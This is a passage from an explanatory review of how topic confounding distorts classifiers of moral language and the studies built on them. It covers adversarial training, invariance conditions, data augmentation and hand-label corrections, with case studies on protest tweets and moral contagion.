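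L_moral also gives extra weight to rare labels. A text that has a label counts more than one that doesn't, by the factor

w = texts without the label / texts with it.

If 5% of texts express fairness, each of them counts 19 times as much as a text that doesn't. This weighting is unrelated to hiding the domain, so Guo and colleagues also tested a version with the adversary but without the weights.

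The researchers compared both versions with ordinary BERT and with a word-list method that needs no labelled texts. The word-list method represents each moral label by the average vector of its words in a moral dictionary, and gives a text the label whose average is closest. The table shows F1, weighted by how common each label is and averaged over the seven combinations of training data they tried for each test dataset.

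| Tested on | Word list | BERT | BERT with adversary | Full DAMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Congress tweets | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| News passages | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

DAMF beat ordinary BERT in all 28 tests. Its best result on the Twitter corpus came from training on the other three datasets, where F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.43. DAMF did worse than the word list in four of the seven tests on the Twitter corpus. Three of those four used a single training dataset, and the other combined the COVID-19 tweets and news passages.

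### Where DAMF's gain comes from

In that best result, the adversary alone raised F1 only from 0.31 to 0.33, and adding the weights for rare labels raised it by another 0.10. Over all 28 tests, the adversary accounts for about a third of the average gain (0.028 of 0.090).

The training settings support the same conclusion. The researchers chose from three speeds at which the adversary's weight, λ_D, could grow during training, and they used the slowest for all four models trained on three datasets. By their formula, λ_D then never reaches 0.04, whereas at the fastest speed it approaches 1. DAMF did best on the Twitter corpus when its adversary had almost no weight.

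Weighting rare labels can also produce many false positives, a problem that F1 partly hides. The researchers tested models trained on the COVID-19 tweets on 370 Congress tweets. Without the weights, the model correctly identified no examples of six of the ten labels. With them, it found 97% of the tweets that express authority, but only 12% of the tweets it flagged for authority expressed it. Those figures imply that it flagged almost four fifths of all the tweets for authority.

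Giving all ten labels to every one of these tweets would produce a weighted F1 of about 0.28. DAMF averaged 0.35 for this combination, and ordinary BERT averaged 0.10. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from flagging more tweets rather than recognising moral content better. The adversary's figures are also uncertain, because the scores for individual labels imply an F1 of 0.24 while the main results give 0.12.

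Guo and colleagues also tested AFLite, which filters the training data instead of changing the model. It repeatedly trains a simple linear classifier on random parts of the data and discards the texts that this classifier gets right, on the theory that easy texts contain shortcuts. AFLite removed half of the Twitter corpus. BERT trained on the remaining tweets scored 0.61 on the COVID-19 tweets, up from 0.49 and better than DAMF's 0.56. But filtering the news passages lowered the score on the same test from 0.32 to 0.23, and the score varied a lot between runs. Over all 28 tests, AFLite averaged 0.30, almost the same as the adversary alone (0.31). AFLite can also discard texts that are easy because their moral content is plain, not because they contain a shortcut.

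DAMF treats the whole Twitter corpus as a single domain, so its adversarial training does not target the differences between tweets about Hurricane Sandy and tweets about the Baltimore protests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The tests measure how well a model carries over to another dataset, but not whether it has stopped using "Sandy" as a sign of care.

### Seven repairs for probes

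The probes for malicious prompts had an AUC 8.4 points lower on held-out datasets than on a random split. Fomin tried seven ways to fix this, and the table shows how each changed the average result on held-out datasets. All used Llama-3.1-8B except the last, which used Gemma-3-27B.

| Repair | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing the directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
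| Weighting prompts by 1/dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/√dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The changes appear to be in accuracy and the gap is in AUC, so one can't be subtracted directly from the other. Still, none of the repairs comes close to closing the gap. Adversarial training had a small average effect, but it gained 13 points on BIPIA and lost 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results between runs, but did not search exhaustively.

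The second repair, subspace projection, is more informative because it made things worse. It starts from a classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset. That classifier's weights pick out directions in the space of activations along which the datasets differ. Fomin took the 16 most important ones and subtracted from each prompt's activations whatever lay along them:

h′ = h − UUᵀh,

where h is the list of activations and the columns of U are the 16 directions. A probe trained on h′ can't use those directions at all.

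In ten trials, removing 16 random directions changed the result by only −0.02 points on average, so the loss came from which directions were removed. Removing the chosen 16 raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin attributes this to partial overlap between the directions for dataset and for harm. About 9.2% of the original probe's weight lay in the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Fomin calls this consistent with overlap but not proof that the two are causally entangled.

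The overlap may come more from the benchmark than from the language model. Most of the datasets have only one label, so a classifier that separates Enron emails from Mosscap's password attacks also separates harmless prompts from malicious ones. The directions it uses would include harm even if the language model represented harm and source separately. A fairer test would look for directions that distinguish datasets within the malicious prompts, and separately within the harmless ones, and remove only those.

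### Which kind of independence?

Comparing domains within each label can give a different result from comparing them overall, and Veitch and colleagues worked out which comparison suits which data. They call a classifier counterfactually invariant if its output for a text would have been the same had the topic been different and everything else unchanged:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)),

where X(z) is the text as it would have been under topic z. Nobody can observe the same post written about both a storm and a protest, so this is impossible to check on ordinary data. But an invariant classifier must also satisfy a condition that is possible to check, and the condition depends on how the label came about.

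| How the data arose | What must be independent of the topic |
|---|---|
| The label shaped the text, as when a critic's opinion shapes a review | Scores among texts with the same label |
| The text determines the label, and a common cause links label and topic | Scores over all texts |
| The text determines the label, and selection links label and topic | Scores among texts with the same label |

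The last row also requires that the topic add nothing to the prediction beyond this artificial link. Training enforces the condition with a penalty on the distance between the score distributions of different topics, measured either overall or separately for each label. Veitch and colleagues warn that the two conditions are generally incompatible. Both are also weaker than invariance, so a classifier can satisfy the right one and still respond to the topic.

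Readers assign moral labels from the text, which rules out the first row. A hurricane that makes people write both "Sandy" and prayers is a common cause, which points to the second row. But the tweets in the Twitter corpus were also selected by their moral wording, which points to the third. The theory gives no clear choice for a corpus with both problems.

The choice matters when base rates differ. In the earlier example, 60% of 1,000 protest posts and 10% of 1,000 storm posts express harm. If the scores over all posts are independent of the event, the classifier must flag the same share of posts in each event. Whatever that share is, it will make at least 500 errors across the two events, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. A classifier that uses only the event to predict harm also reaches 75%. A perfect classifier would violate the independence condition because it would flag 60% of the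 protest posts and 10% of the storm posts.

Comparing scores within each label avoids this limit. A perfect classifier passes because it gives harm posts the same score in both events, and the event-only classifier fails. Standard domain-adversarial training compares the events overall, without separating posts by label. If it removes all event information from the representation, no label predictor using that representation can exceed 75% accuracy in this example.

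Even with the right condition, the guarantee has much the same limits as the one for back-door adjustment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier on the training data is also the best one on new data, but only if the overall share of each label and the way causes work are the same in both.

### Invariant and group-robust training

Invariant risk minimisation instead looks for a representation of the text for which the same final classifier is best in every training event. The idea is that a word with a stable meaning, unlike a shortcut, will predict the label equally well in every event.

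Differences in base rates also cause problems for this method. In the example from the previous section, "suffering" was equally informative in both events, but a post containing it had a 0.88 chance of expressing harm in the protest and a 0.36 chance in the storm. The method would reject the word because no single probability is right for both events. But it would accept a representation that includes the event's name, because the final classifier can then use one rule for posts with "Sandy" and another for posts with "FreddieGray", and this pair of rules is the best possible in each event. The method can only expose a shortcut that occurs in several events.

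Group-robust training aims to improve a classifier's worst results instead of its average. Fomin describes two versions. For Group DRO, researchers first define groups, such as storm posts that express harm, and training minimises the error on the worst group. Just Train Twice needs no groups. It trains a classifier once, then trains again with more weight on the texts that the first round got wrong.

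The second version works well on the two-event example. A classifier that uses only the event gets 500 posts wrong: the 400 harmless protest posts and the 100 storm posts that express harm. If each of these counts three times, harm makes up 33% of the protest data and 25% of the storm data, so the event now predicts the label only weakly. But this works only when some posts differ from the usual label for their event. In a collection of single-label datasets, a classifier that only recognises the dataset makes no errors, so the second round has nothing to correct.

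### When one event supplies the label

An adversary has a worse problem with such data. Suppose the training set contains only AdvBench, where every prompt is harmful, and Dolly, where none is. Guessing the label and guessing the dataset are now the same task. If the two classifiers do equally well, their errors are the same number L, and the feature extractor minimises

L − λL = (1 − λ)L.

With λ below 1, the model learns the same shortcut as before, only more slowly. With λ = 1, it learns nothing, and with a larger λ, it learns to remove all information about harm. No value of λ makes it keep information about harm while removing information about the dataset, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

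The Twitter corpus is less extreme, but one event can still dominate a label. The #MeToo tweets account for 941 of the 1,573 degradation labels. About 19% of #MeToo tweets have the label, compared with 2.1% of tweets in the other six subsets. If an adversary made #MeToo tweets indistinguishable from the rest, a classifier that flagged the right number of tweets in the other subsets would flag only about 103 #MeToo tweets and miss at least 838 of the 941. Real adversaries hide the event only partly, so the classifier would miss fewer tweets, but a stronger adversary would bring the number closer to 838.

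Comparing scores within each label avoids this flaw, but like back-door adjustment, it needs examples of each label in every event, and the hate-speech subset has only 4 fairness tweets. Veitch and colleagues compute their penalty on each small batch of training texts. If batches of 64 tweets were drawn at random from the whole corpus, only about one batch in 137 would contain any of those four. The penalty would rarely include them, and when it did, it would use one tweet to represent its whole subset.

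### Rewriting the training texts

If no texts exist for some combinations of topic and label, people can write them. In counterfactual data augmentation, an editor changes a text as little as possible to flip its label, and researchers add the edited text to the training set. An editor might turn a sexist tweet about football commentators into a harmless one that still mentions football. The word "football" then appears with both labels, so it no longer predicts either one.

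Editing posts in both directions removes the link between event and label completely. In the two-event example, each harm post gets a harmless twin and each harmless post gets a harmful one, so harm posts make up exactly 50% of the posts about each event. If editors only turn harm posts into harmless ones, the shares become 37.5% for the protest and 9.1% for the storm, a smaller gap that still makes the event a strong clue to the label.

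Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared edits by people with edits by language models. Edits made up half of the training data for hate speech, where some added hate and others removed it, and a quarter for sexism, where all of them removed it. They trained every classifier on the same amount of data, so that any benefit would come from the kind of text and not the amount.

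RoBERTa classifiers trained with the human edits scored lower on new texts from the original dataset but higher on almost all the other datasets. Edits by ChatGPT helped nearly as much, but edits by two smaller models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, gave poor results. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best.

The smaller models often failed to flip the label. Given "I do not like female engineering teachers", Polyjuice produced "I do not like female managers teachers", which is still sexist. ChatGPT rewrote the sentence to express no preference for female or male teachers. Sen and colleagues assumed that every edit had worked and labelled it accordingly, so each failure added a wrong label to the training data. They did this to test how well a fully automatic process works, and they recommend that people check the labels.

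These edits can also create a new shortcut. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that classifiers trained on edited texts flagged more harmless texts as sexist or hateful than classifiers trained without the edited texts. The problem was worst when the edits directly targeted the sexism or hate. The paper suggests that words for groups of people may be the cause. If editors often make a text harmless by deleting "women", the classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism.

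More recent methods choose automatically which words to change. *SALAD* (2025) measures how much accuracy falls without each part of speech, such as nouns or verbs. It treats the parts of speech that matter most as causes of the label and uses a language model to change those words. This could fail on confounded data, because a classifier that relies on the storm name "Sandy" would lose accuracy without proper nouns. *SALAD* would then treat proper nouns as a cause of the label, and the language model might replace the storm's name instead of the moral content.

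To repair the Twitter corpus this way, editors would have to write moral content into some tweets as well as remove it from others. Removing degradation from #MeToo tweets would make the event a weaker clue, but the classifier would still have only 91 storm tweets that express degradation to learn from.

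## What happens to research findings that rest on such classifiers?

Researchers often use a classifier's output in a larger study. They may label millions of posts automatically, then compare the share of moral posts before and after an event, or test whether people share moral posts more often than other posts. If the classifier makes different errors in the groups being compared, it can produce a false difference or hide a real one. Researchers can correct for this by labelling a random sample by hand, but they need many labels to get a precise answer.

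### A difference that doesn't exist

Suppose 30% of posts about a strike and 30% of posts about a flood express concern about harm. On the strike, a classifier catches 90% of the harm posts and falsely flags 40% of the others. On the flood, it catches 40% and falsely flags 5%. With true share π, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, it reports a share of

π*r* + (1 − π)*f*.

For the strike this is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%, and for the flood 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that people worry about harm more than three times as often during the strike as during the flood, and collecting more posts would make that conclusion look more certain.

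Errors that stay the same across events distort a comparison less. If the classifier caught 90% and falsely flagged 40% in both events, it would report 55% for each, which is too high but correctly shows no difference. It would still shrink any real difference, multiplying it by *r* − *f*, here 0.5, so true shares of 30% and 50% would come out as 55% and 65%.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the general condition for an unbiased regression on predicted labels:

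E[Ŷ − Y | X] = 0,

where Y is the true label, Ŷ the predicted one and X the variables under study, here the event. The errors must average zero in every group. In the example they average +25 percentage points for the strike and −14.5 for the flood. (An equal average error in both events would also leave the difference between them intact.) The paper adds that language models differ in their errors, so the choice of model can change the result of a study.

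The accuracy of moral language measures can vary a lot between events. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) checked a set of word lists against the human labels in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. The lists had an AUC of 0.83 on the #MeToo tweets but only 0.52, almost the same as guessing, on the hate-speech subset.

Switching to another measure can also change a finding. Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier study of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a personal conflict. The earlier study used a word list and found that every moral foundation except fairness was prominent in posts about family and marriage. Using their own classifier, Mformer, Nguyen and colleagues found that only loyalty was. The two methods also disagreed on most of the forum's 47 topics. Mformer scores better on labelled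 test sets, but nobody hand-labelled these posts to check which result was right.

### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a remedy called design-based supervised learning (DSL). Researchers draw a random sample of posts, with a known chance of selection for each, and label it by hand. They then replace every prediction with

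Ỹᵢ = Ŷᵢ + (Rᵢ / pᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ),

where Rᵢ is 1 if post *i* is in the hand-labelled sample and 0 if not, and pᵢ is its chance of selection. Posts outside the sample keep their predicted label. Finally, the researchers analyse the corrected values as they would have analysed the labels.

Suppose each event in the example has 10,000 posts and the researchers label 1,000 posts from each, so pᵢ is 0.1 and each error they find counts ten times. A harm post the classifier missed gets the value 0 + 10 × 1 = 10, and a false alarm gets 1 − 10 × 1 = −9. These values make no sense for a single post, but they add up to the right total.

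| | Strike | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the classifier flagged | 5,500 | 1,550 |
| Missed harm posts in the sample | 30 | 180 |
| False alarms in the sample | 280 | 35 |
| Corrected total | 5,500 + 300 − 2,800 = 3,000 | 1,550 + 1,800 − 350 = 3,000 |

Both events come out at 30%. The table uses the average result, and a real sample would miss it by a little.

The correction works because Rᵢ / pᵢ averages 1 over possible samples, so on average the prediction cancels out and leaves the true label. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), DSL stays valid however biased the predictions are, as long as researchers know each text's chance of selection and no text has a chance close to zero. They don't need to know why the classifier fails or whether topic contributes. But the method treats the hand labels as correct, so if the topic biases the readers who assign them, that bias remains.

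### What the correction costs

With 1,000 hand labels per event, the corrected estimate of the difference between the strike and the flood has a 95% interval of about ±3.9 percentage points. Using only the hand labels would give ±3.8. The classifier is so poor on the strike that correcting it adds more noise than its predictions remove.

Egami and colleagues reduce this problem by training a second model on some of the hand labels to improve the predictions. In the example, that could narrow the interval to about ±3.4 points. A better classifier would narrow it more, to about ±2.1 points if it caught 90% of the harm posts and falsely flagged 5% of the others in both events.

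With only 100 labels per event, the interval would be about ±13 points. That is narrow enough to expose the false difference of 39.5 points, but a researcher could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. *Large Language Model Hacking* notes more generally that such corrections reduce the risk of a false finding but don't explicitly control the risk of missing a true one.

Two easier options don't work. The first is to replace predictions with hand labels only where those labels exist, which in the example would change the reported shares only to 52.5% and 17%. The second is to reuse an existing labelled corpus as the random sample. The Twitter corpus is unsuitable because Hoover and colleagues used a word-score filter that excluded all tweets with middling scores.

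Much of the recent work is about getting more out of each hand label. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares DSL with prediction-powered inference, a similar method from 2023. It notes that researchers have no formula for predicting when either method will beat buying more expert labels. The intervals above were easy to calculate because the example fixes the error rates, which a researcher doesn't know in advance.

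*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's full set of probabilities, rather than only its most likely label, can change the precision researchers get after correction. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where the human readers also make mistakes.

### Moral tweets and arrests in Baltimore

One well-known finding rests on a classifier trained on the Baltimore tweets. Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*, studied 18 million tweets from cities with protests over the death of Freddie Gray. They trained a neural network on 4,800 hand-labelled tweets and used it to flag moral content in the rest. For each hour, they averaged the number of tweets flagged for each of the five moral foundations.

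Mooijman and colleagues first compared the period's 4 days with violent protests, 11 with peaceful ones and 12 with none. The count of moral tweets was 1.88 times as high on violent days as on days without a protest, while peaceful days showed no clear increase. They point out that people may simply have tweeted about the violence after it happened.

They therefore also compared hours, using arrests in the Baltimore area as a stand-in for violence. When the number of moral tweets over four hours was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), arrests in the next hour were 1.27 times as high, after accounting for earlier arrests. Arrests also predicted later moral tweets. The researchers call these results "suggestive" because the data were noisy and covered a short period.

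This classifier was trained on the event it measured, so the drop in performance that classifiers of moral values show on new events is not the main concern here. It agreed with the human labels on 89% of held-out tweets. Mooijman and colleagues also cite evidence from Lin and colleagues that the network's labels are hard to tell from a person's, but that test used tweets about Hurricane Sandy. Neither result shows whether the error rate was the same on violent and quiet days.

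Topic could matter in another way, because these citywide tweets mix talk about the protests with everyday chat. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 tweets concern Freddie Gray on a day without a protest, and 35,000 of 108,000 do on a violent day. If 60% of those tweets and 10% of all others are moral on both days, the number of moral tweets rises from 15,000 to 28,300, a factor of 1.89, although the share of moral tweets within each group stays the same.

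In this invented case, the classifier makes no mistakes. If it also treated the name "Freddie Gray" as a sign of moral content, the increase would look even larger.

Mooijman and colleagues checked whether a rise in overall Twitter use could explain their result. Total tweets were only 8% higher on violent days, and the number of moral tweets per 1,000 rose about as much as the total number of moral tweets. But the invented case has the same 8% increase, and its rate of moral tweets rises by a factor of 1.75, close to the 1.77 they found. The check rules out a rise in overall Twitter use as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out an increase in tweets about the protests.

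The finding may still be right. People may really have moralized the protests more on violent days, but the published figures can't separate that from a shift in subject. It would help to label 200 random tweets from each of the 27 days for both subject and moral content. That is 5,400 tweets, slightly fewer than the Baltimore subset already contains. Researchers could also add the hourly number of protest tweets to the model of arrests and see whether moral tweets still predict arrests. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to forecast arrests, since talk about a protest may itself be a useful warning sign.

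The paper's three experiments don't depend on the classifier. Participants read about the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and said how much they saw protesting against it as a moral issue. The more they saw it as one, the more acceptable they found violence against the far right. In the two experiments that also told participants whether most Americans shared their values, this held only for those told that most did. These results support the idea that moral conviction makes violence more acceptable, though the experiments measured attitudes, not behavior at protests.

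### When text is the remedy

"Text and confounding" can also refer to using text to remove a confounder from a study of something else. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug saves lives, and doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients. The patients' records may contain no score for how ill they were, but the doctors' notes describe it. Researchers can use the notes to compare patients who were equally ill. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor reviewed such methods in 2020. A 2022 survey by Feder and colleagues covers both this use of text and the use of causal ideas to make classifiers more robust.

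The drug study uses text to measure a variable to adjust for when estimating a treatment's effect, whereas topic confounding arises when the goal is to label the text itself. Both problems can occur in the same study. A program that estimates severity from the notes may do so badly at one hospital, and the adjustment will then be incomplete.

Topic can also confound research on why some posts spread, because a tweet's topic can affect both how much moral language it uses and how many people share it. A researcher who wants to know the effect of moral language could use the text to identify each tweet's topic, then compare tweets on the same topic.

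### Does moral language spread further?

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, reported an effect they called moral contagion. In tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each additional word with both moral and emotional meaning, such as "kill", "protest" or "compassion", was associated with about 20% more retweets. They counted these words using a fixed list, so there was no classifier that could have learned a shortcut from training data.

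Burton and colleagues reproduced the result on the original tweets, then repeated the analysis on tweets about six other subjects. For comparison, they tested an absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", in which the letters X, Y and Z make a tweet spread. The table shows the factor by which sharing changed with each additional word or letter, where 1 means no change. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

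| Subject | Tweets | Moral-emotional words | Letters X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15* | 1.08* |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91* | 1.13* |
| Mueller Report | 39,068 | 1.28* | 1.12* |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 | 1.01* |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 | 0.89* |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing on two subjects and less on one. The COVID-19 result disappeared (1.01) once the researchers controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers. The letters were associated with more sharing on four subjects. In five of the six sets, the number of these letters predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did.

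Longer tweets tend to contain more of any letter, so length may be part of the reason. Burton and colleagues included length among the controls when they ran dozens of versions of the analysis on the three largest sets. The typical effect of the letters was still positive in all three, while the typical effect of moral-emotional words was positive in two and slightly negative in the third, #MeToo. They conclude that moral contagion may well exist and that laboratory work seems to support it, but that correlations in large collections of tweets are weak evidence for it.

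Differences between broad subjects such as gun control and climate change can't explain the original effect, because each analysis stayed within one subject. Differences in topic within a subject might explain it. For example, a tweet that reports a mass shooting is likely to contain "kill", and people may share it because of the news. Both studies controlled for the author's followers and whether the tweet had a link or picture, but not for what the tweet was about within the broader debate. Nobody seems to have shown that these narrower topics account for the effect. Comparing tweets about the same shooting or the same bill would test this directly.

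Later evidence supports an average effect. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original analysis in a preregistered study of 849,266 new messages and found a ratio of 1.15. When they combined 27 studies from five laboratories, the ratio was 1.12 (95% interval: 1.06 to 1.19). The effect also appeared when they used GPT-3.5 to measure the moral-emotional content.

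An average above 1 can include topics where the effect is absent or reversed, so it doesn't contradict the mixed results of Burton and colleagues. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional language spread widely on Chinese social media when people blamed individuals for a problem, but that the effect weakened or reversed on questions of how institutions govern. More studies of the same kind would not remove a confounder that they all share.

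The choice of measure may matter as much as the choice of subject. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a report on work in progress, used GPT-4.1-nano to detect moral foundations in all nine sets of tweets. For #MeToo, the ratio was 0.91 with word lists and 1.92 with GPT-4.1-nano, so a negative effect became a large positive one. For gun control it rose from 0.98 to 3.73, while for same-sex marriage it hardly changed (0.99 to 0.97).

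Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger effects to better measurement, but the language model's F1 on human-labelled tweets was only slightly higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.68 and 0.69 for two versions of the word list. The two sets of ratios may also measure different things. For five of the six newer subjects, the word-list ratios are identical to those that Burton and colleagues published for moral-emotional words, whereas the language model detected moral foundations, with or without emotion. And if the model's output entered the analysis as a label that each tweet either had or lacked, the resulting ratios are not comparable with ratios per additional word.
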